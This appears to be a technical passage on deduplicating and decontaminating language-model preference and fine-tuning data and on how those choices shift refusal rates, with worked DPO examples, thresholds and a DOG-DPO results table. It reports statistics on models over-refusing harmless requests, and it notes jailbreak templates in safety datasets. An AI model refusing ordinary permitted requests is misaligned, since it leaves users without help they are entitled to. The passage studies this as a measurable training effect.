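A long instruction that appears in many conversations can make unrelated requests look alike. Suppose two conversations begin with the same 300-word system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before the user's message. One user then asks a 15-word question about tax, and the other a 15-word question about gardening. Even if the questions have no words in common, the conversations have a word-pair similarity of about 0.91.

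Jailbreak templates cause the same error. MinHash will probably merge two different harmful requests if both are placed inside the same 300-word story, and it will fail to match the same request inside two different stories. In a dataset like Egida, it could therefore remove much of the variety in topics while leaving many copies of each request. Comparing the original requests gives a much better count when they are available as a separate field.

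Leaving out the system prompt solves the problem for ordinary conversations, but it can merge examples that should stay separate. For example, "What is photosynthesis?" needs different answers if one system prompt requires French and another requires an explanation for a five-year-old.

Added constraints produce the opposite error. If someone appends 30 words of formatting instructions to the bread prompt, the similarity to the original falls to 0.43, although every word of the original is still there. A containment score catches this case, because it divides the number of shared pieces by the number in the shorter text alone:

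$$C(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|}$$

Here the score is 1. Containment would also be useful for the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 mixtures, which include many such prompts.

### Settings in practice

In *INFUSER*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) used both measures to check whether Olmo 3's SFT data already contained the textbook passages behind their method's training questions. They compared 12,260 passages and 800 exam questions with the SFT examples, using runs of 13 words, 128 hash functions and a threshold of 0.8 for both Jaccard similarity and containment.

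For each SFT example, they joined the user's messages to the model's answers. They left out system prompts, which mostly contained standard instructions for calling functions. They also skipped texts shorter than 200 characters, which would exclude the bread prompt on its own.

The program found no matches. This is good evidence against long verbatim copies, but Chen and colleagues point out that the settings can't detect paraphrases or summaries. They also ran a looser scan that compared runs of five words, and found two passages from a chemistry textbook that shared 20–30% of those runs with SFT prompts. When they read the passages, they saw that the overlap was stock phrases that appear in many exercises.

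Checks of this kind have long used runs of 13 words. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, describes searching the training data for 13-word runs that also appeared in test sets. In a later analysis, the OpenAI team adjusted the length for each test and capped it at 13 words for performance reasons. Their choice therefore doesn't show that 13 words is an especially good length for separating copies from originals, particularly in short prompts.

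| Work | Text compared | Method | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Conversation and both responses | Exact match | None needed |
| CuratorKIT | Depends on the type of data | SHA-256 | None needed |
| CuratorKIT | Depends on the type of data | MinHash, runs of three characters | 0.85 by default |
| CuratorKIT | Depends on the type of data | Embedding search | 0.92 in an example |
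| Lee and colleagues | Whole documents | MinHash, runs of five words, then edit similarity | 0.8 for both |
| Chen and colleagues | User and assistant messages | MinHash, runs of 13 words, with containment | 0.8 for both |
| Ma and colleagues | Prompts for images | Embedding search | 0.8 |

The three thresholds of 0.8 aren't equivalent, because one applies to runs of five words, another to runs of 13 words and the third to the output of an embedding model. A reported share of duplicates in a dataset is hard to interpret without the key, the size of the pieces and the threshold. Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) include such a share, counted with MinHash, among the 24 features that their system *TuneAhead* uses to predict the results of fine-tuning.

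### Choosing a threshold

Since no threshold works everywhere, developers have to read examples from their own data. A practical procedure has four steps:

1. Collect candidate pairs with a loose threshold, such as 0.6.
2. Sort them into narrow ranges of similarity, such as 0.80 to 0.85.
3. Read about 50 random pairs from each range, without seeing their scores, and mark whether both prompts ask for the same thing.
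4. Choose the lowest threshold above which the share of false matches is acceptable.

Fifty pairs give only a rough estimate. If 40 are true duplicates, the share in the whole range could plausibly be from about 69% to 91%. Developers should also sample code, maths, general chat and safety prompts separately, because a threshold that works for recipes may merge different maths problems.

Lee and colleagues set a threshold for a different method, which searches for long passages that occur more than once. They plotted how often repeated passages of each length occurred, then read matches of 25 tokens and found no false positives. They doubled the minimum length to 50 tokens to be safe. This caution makes sense for documents, but many prompts are shorter than 50 tokens, so the method would miss their duplicates.

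Reading the matches matters because shared wording can be accidental. *SRPO* (2026) reports checking training data for eight-token runs that also appeared in several benchmarks. The check flagged three maths problems, all because of common phrases such as "find the value of x such that". Liu and colleagues found that even with 13-word runs, about 23% of the flagged examples in one check were false positives.

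A high cosine similarity doesn't prove that two prompts are duplicates either. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for programming problems equivalent to those in two benchmarks. Among the closest matches, between 60% and 85% of the pairs with a cosine above 0.8 were true duplicates. The rate fell steeply at lower similarities.

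They then tested how many of the duplicates they had found text matching would catch. MinHash at a threshold of 0.8, combined with a check for shared runs of 13 words, removed 0.09% of the duplicates for one benchmark and none for the other. This comparison exaggerates the weakness of MinHash for ordinary prompts, because the team had used embeddings to find the duplicates and counted a training problem as a duplicate even if it only supplied the key idea for solving the benchmark problem. Still, a clean MinHash report does not show that a dataset contains no paraphrases.

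A language model can label more pairs than people have time to read, but its labels need checking. Spiesberger and colleagues compared their judge model's labels with their own on 190 pairs. The judge identified at least 96% of exact or equivalent problems and wrongly labelled at most 5.5% of non-duplicates as duplicates. It did worse when one problem covered only part of another, missing 30.4% of these pairs for one benchmark and 16.5% for the other.

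A developer who reads the matched pairs can spot false matches but not the duplicates that the search missed. To estimate what share it misses, the developer can add known near-copies to the dataset, such as prompts that have been paraphrased or given a different number or an extra constraint, and count how many the search finds.

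## What removing duplicates changes

After a search has grouped the copies in a dataset, the developer must decide whether to keep them. Deleting copies changes how much each prompt counts in training, so it can make a model more or less likely to refuse.

### Copies as weight

The DPO gradient is an average over pairs, so the contributions of identical pairs add up. If a dataset of $N$ pairs contains $k$ copies of one pair, together they contribute

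$$-\frac{k}{N}\,\beta\,w\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big)$$

At any given point in training, $k$ copies of a pair contribute exactly $k$ times as much as one copy. Over a whole pass, however, training reaches the copies one after another, and each one usually lowers the pair weight $w$ of the next, so 800 copies have less than 800 times the total effect of one.

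In the earlier example with fiction prompts, 1,100 pairs preferred compliance and 400 preferred refusal. Suppose 800 of the 1,100 are copies of a single pair. Keeping one copy leaves 301 pairs for compliance and 400 for refusal. The fiction prompts' contribution at the first step changes from 350 units towards compliance to 49.5 towards refusal. A model that treats all fiction prompts alike would settle at a margin of log(400/301), or about 0.28, in favour of refusal, instead of 1.0 in favour of compliance.

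The 800 copies might have done less damage than this suggests, because they all concern one request. Among the other fictional requests, 400 pairs favor refusal and 300 favor compliance. The copies can reverse that majority only if each one affects the other fiction prompts more than 12.5% as strongly as a pair written for those prompts would. At 12.5%, the 800 copies are equivalent to 100 pairs, which cancels the difference.

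### When deduplication weakens refusals

Removing duplicates can also have the opposite effect on the same 10,400 harmful prompts. Outside fiction, 7,400 pairs preferred refusal and 1,500 preferred compliance. Suppose that 6,200 of the refusal pairs come from 50 jailbreak templates, each wrapped around 124 different requests. A near-duplicate filter that matches the shared wording keeps one prompt per template, which leaves 1,250 refusal pairs. A majority of 5,900 pairs for refusal becomes a majority of 250 for compliance, even though no request occurred twice.

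Safety data may be especially prone to this error. Developers often generate refusal examples from templates, while pairs that favour compliance can come from real conversations with much more varied wording. A filter that applies the same threshold to both would then delete mostly refusals.

Some repetition is also deliberate. The SFT mixture for Tülu 3 includes 24 prompts with handwritten answers, which Lambert and colleagues repeated to make 240 examples. Removing duplicates from the finished mixture would undo this.

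Deduplicating prompts does not fix repetitive answers, so a deduplicated dataset could still cause over-refusal. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) describes safety data with diverse prompts but answers that reuse a few phrases, such as "I'm sorry, but". Models fine-tuned on such data tended to refuse harmless requests.

### Deciding what to keep

The simplest rule is to keep the first copy, as *SP^2DPO* did for the 11 repeated records in UltraFeedback. It makes no difference which copy is kept when the pairs are identical, but near-duplicates can differ in label or licence. Which of them comes first usually depends on the order in which someone joined the source files, so a developer may do better to keep the copy with the most reliable label or the clearest licence.

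#### Copies with opposite labels

Developers should resolve conflicting labels before removing duplicates. Suppose a harmful request occurs four times with the same two responses, and the refusal is labelled as the better response in three of them. Training on all four pairs would favour refusal. If the developer keeps one copy at random, there is a one-in-four chance that it is the one labelled in favour of compliance. Training on that copy would push the model towards compliance, with no opposing pair to limit the effect.

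For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues check labels with two reward models, the first of which they trained on human-verified pairs. They keep a pair if its label agrees with the first model and with either the second model or a group of language-model judges. They correct contradictory labels or give them less weight. About a quarter of their pairs concern subjective or controversial questions, and the conflicts are concentrated in those pairs.

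This procedure works best when one answer is clearly better. Whether a model should refuse a borderline request depends on the developer's policy, which a general reward model may not reflect. It therefore makes sense to apply the written policy first, have a person read the cases it doesn't settle, and drop the pairs that remain undecided. The developer should also check that the system prompts match before treating two labels as contradictory.

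#### One prompt with several pairs

Four answers to a prompt produce six pairs, some more useful for safety than others. If one answer to a harmful request refuses and three comply, three pairs contrast a refusal with compliance and the other three compare two compliant answers. If three refuse and one complies, three pairs still contrast refusal with compliance, but the other three compare two refusals. The refusal experiments by Razin and colleagues suggest that training on pairs of two refusals can reduce refusals. A developer who wants several pairs per harmful prompt can keep only those that contrast refusal with compliance. In both cases, keeping one pair at random would miss that contrast half the time.

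#### Capping copies

A developer can also limit the number of copies instead of keeping just one. In the fiction example, a cap of 10 leaves 310 pairs favoring compliance and 400 favoring refusal, and a cap of 100 leaves the two sides equal. Giving each copy a smaller weight in the loss has a similar effect without deleting any data.

A cap makes sense when how often a prompt appears is informative, for example because many real users ask the same question. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a multilingual collection of web text for pretraining that keeps one document from each group of near-duplicates and records the size of the group. Its developers could then test ways of repeating some documents according to how common they had been. With the same record, users of a preference dataset could restore or cap the copies themselves.

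Removing duplicates also changes the remaining prompts' shares of the dataset, whichever rule a developer chooses. If a dataset has 260,000 pairs, 26,000 of them from safety sources, deleting 60,000 duplicate maths and chat pairs raises the safety share from 10% to 13%.

### Decontamination

Training data can also contain prompts from the tests. Decontamination removes training examples that overlap with the prompts used to evaluate the model. Suppose a test contains 1,000 harmful requests, and 200 of them also occur in the training data with refusals as the chosen responses. A model that refuses all 200 of these but only 80% of the others scores 84%, four points above its refusal rate on the requests it wasn't trained on. If the chosen responses complied with the requests, the overlap would make the model look less safe than it is.

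#### The Tülu 3 rule

Lambert and colleagues compared only the users' messages, because developers often regenerate the answers. Their rule has three steps:

1. A token in a test prompt counts as matched if it lies in a run of eight tokens that also occurs in a given training prompt.
2. The two prompts overlap if more than half of the test prompt's tokens match.
3. A training dataset is contaminated if its prompts overlap with more than 2% of the prompts in any test.

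The team removed every dataset that overlapped this much with the tests reserved for the final evaluation. When a dataset overlapped with tests used during development, the team removed the whole dataset if that didn't noticeably hurt the model, and otherwise removed only the matching examples. WildChat lost 5.4% of its GPT-4 conversations because of overlap with safety tests, compared with 1.1% for WildGuardMix and 0.7% for WildJailbreak. WildChat may have lost more because real users often paste well-known jailbreaks into chatbots, and safety tests contain many of the same ones.

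The rule counts a dataset as clean even if it contains six of a test's 300 prompts, which could change the score by up to two points. It can also miss short prompts that have been slightly changed. If each token is a word, changing the sixth word of a 12-word prompt leaves no run of eight matching words for the rule to detect.

The team tried embeddings as well, but couldn't easily tell a paraphrase from a prompt on the same subject.

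#### The Skywork-Reward-V2 rule

Liu and colleagues removed any pair that shared a run of 13 words with the first message of a test prompt. This rule is stricter for long prompts, where one shared sentence is enough to remove a pair, but it misses even exact copies of test prompts with 12 words or fewer. The team therefore ran a second check that used runs of five to 13 words and included the responses, and had a language model discard accidental matches. This check found no further contamination.

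Both rules would flag two different harmful requests as duplicates if they shared the same long jailbreak template. That may be right for a jailbreak test, because training on the template exposes the model to part of what the test measures. But removing these duplicates also removes training data about requests that the test doesn't contain.

#### More recent methods

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combines the two kinds of search and adds a judge. For each test question, the developers look for training prompts that share runs of 8 or 13 words with it or have similar embeddings. Claude Opus 4.6 then examines the closest candidates, and the developers remove only those it labels as contamination above a set severity.

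The judge matters because filtering by similarity alone can remove far too much. In *What Should We Remove?*, Xin (2026) tested several removal rules on maths problems for reinforcement learning. With a cosine threshold of 0.80, 52 of 59 sampled removals were distinct problems that should have stayed. No threshold up to 0.98 reached the target of 90% correct removals. A policy that used a judge was right in 98.1% of the cases that reviewers could settle, and found 98.2% of the contaminated problems among the candidates. Nobody appears to have run the same test on harmful requests, where the equivalent mistake would be deleting every prompt about explosives because one test prompt mentions them.

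#### What happens to the scores

Some Tülu 3 scores fell slightly after repeated decontamination. This could mean that the overlap had inflated the earlier scores, that the removed examples had been useful, or both. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), which describes an earlier dataset for training reward models, reports that scores instead rose in most categories after the developers removed prompts that overlapped with the tests. One therefore can't estimate the amount of contamination from the change in score alone.

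Duplicates can also appear in both the training data and a developer's own validation set. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) describes setting aside 1,300 random pairs from Dolci Instruct DPO and training on the other 258,622, with no further deduplication. Any prompt that appears more than once in Dolci could be in both sets and make the validation results look better than they should. Lee and colleagues avoided this in their pretraining data by deleting the training copy and keeping the one in the test or validation set.

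### Effects on trained models

Lambert and colleagues ran three relevant experiments for Tülu 3 in 2024, all aimed at general performance. In the first, they trained on larger and larger sets of unique prompts, and several scores improved.

In the second experiment, they kept UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts but made more pairs from the four answers to each, which gave datasets of 180,000 and 383,000 pairs. Training on the largest dataset gave about the same average score as training on the original, although it had six times as many pairs. Scores on AlpacaEval, GSM8K and the reading test DROP fell slightly as the number of pairs grew. The team concluded that adding new prompts is more worthwhile than adding new pairs for old prompts. The experiment repeated prompts with different pairs of responses, so it doesn't show how exact copies affect training.

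The third experiment compared 100,000 prompts that the model had already seen in SFT with unused prompts from the same sources. The unused prompts did slightly better, but adding unused WildChat prompts to a mixture that reused WildChat prompts from SFT lowered its average from 62.27 to 61.55. The final mixtures contain both reused and unused prompts.

#### Lessons from pretraining

Older evidence for deduplication comes from pretraining. In 2021, Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4's training set and 61 times in its validation set. Models trained on deduplicated text repeated memorised passages about a tenth as often as models trained on the original text. They also needed fewer training steps to predict new text at least as well.

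The finding about test overlap applies directly to preference data, but the finding about memorisation may not. This is because pretraining teaches a model to reproduce text, whereas DPO trains it to favour one response over another, often in a single pass through the data. Even for pretraining, the benefit of deduplication varies by language, and *FineWeb2* reports general improvements in performance of very different sizes.

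#### DOG-DPO

The strongest evidence that a safety dataset can shrink without much loss comes from a method that does more than remove duplicates. *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) pooled about 259,000 pairs from five safety datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF and part of Egida, and selected 30,000 of them (11.6%) for training.

Like the activation ranking used on OLMo 2, the method compares a model's activations for the two responses in each pair. From the differences it computes a list of features and a strength $q$ for each pair. It then builds the selection one pair at a time, favouring pairs that are both strong and unlike those already selected. For two pairs with similarity $K$, the quantity it tries to increase is the logarithm of

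$$q_1^2\,q_2^2\,(1-K^2)$$

An exact copy has a $K$ of 1, which makes this zero, so the method is very unlikely to select it. But it also passes over pairs with completely different prompts if their responses differ in a similar way. The method selects for variety in what a model can learn from the pairs, whereas deduplication removes only repeated text.

The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 1B. "Attacks resisted" is 100% minus the average attack success rate on four benchmarks. "Refused" is the over-refusal rate on the safe XSTest prompts, where each partial refusal counts as half a refusal.

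| Training pairs | Llama: attacks resisted | Llama: refused | Gemma: attacks resisted | Gemma: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 12.8% | 61.6% | 21.8% |
| 30,000 at random | 81.1% | 16.0% | 69.2% | 24.4% |
| 30,000 by DOG-DPO | 96.6% | 15.7% | 77.3% | 22.3% |
| All 259,000 | 97.7% | 16.3% | 74.4% | 25.0% |

On Llama, the selected pairs achieved about 95% of the full pool's improvement, and on Gemma they did better than the full pool. Both models over-refused slightly less than with the full pool. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports a similar result for fine-tuning, where adding more and more safety examples brought smaller gains and more over-refusal than using a small, well-chosen set.

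It's less clear how much of the gain comes from avoiding redundancy. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that ranks pairs by strength and ignores how similar they are. Llama trained on 30,000 pairs chosen this way resisted 96.1% of attacks, half a point less than with the full method. With 10,000 pairs, the gap was almost five points (90.8% against 95.6%). Variety seems to matter most when the dataset is small. The reported training settings use a single random seed, so the half-point difference could be chance.

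The method isn't a safe way to resolve conflicting copies either, because its main features are squared and don't change when a pair's labels are swapped. It could barely distinguish a pair that prefers refusal from a copy that prefers compliance, so it could select either one. The results also may not hold for a general mixture, because the whole pool is safety data, in which the two responses usually differ sharply.

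### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to change only the number of duplicate prompts in preference data and then measure refusals. The closest one repeats pretraining text instead. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of a small OLMo 2 model on different text in the last stretch of pretraining, then gave each copy the same SFT and the same DPO on UltraFeedback. One copy was trained on safety text, repeated 2.3 times to fill the available space, and another on ordinary web text without repetition. DPO lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 24.0 points in the first model and 32.2 in the second. Because the two copies differed in both the subject of the text and the amount of repetition, the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from repetition.

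A direct test could start from the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B and use three versions of its preference data, all with 260,000 pairs:

| Version | Different harmful prompts | Copies of each | Harmful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| B | 500 | 16 | 8,000 |
| C | 8,000 | 1 | 8,000 |

General pairs would fill the rest of each version. The same source models would generate all the responses, and the preferred response would be a refusal in three quarters of the harmful pairs in each version. Comparing A with B would show the effect of extra copies, and comparing B with C would show whether 7,500 new prompts have a larger effect than 7,500 copies.

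The researchers could sample many answers to each test prompt and have a model judge them, as in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. They would need separate results for the training prompts, paraphrases of them and unrelated harmful requests, because duplicates might strengthen refusals only on the prompts they repeat. They would also need to test harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to detect over-refusal. They would have to run each version several times, with different seeds and different samples of 500 prompts, because chance can shift the results.

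A second test, closer to what developers do, would remove near-duplicates from Dolci at a stated threshold and compare the result with removing the same number of pairs at random from each prompt category. Both versions would have the same amount of data and the same mix of prompt categories, so any difference in refusals would come from which pairs the filter removed.
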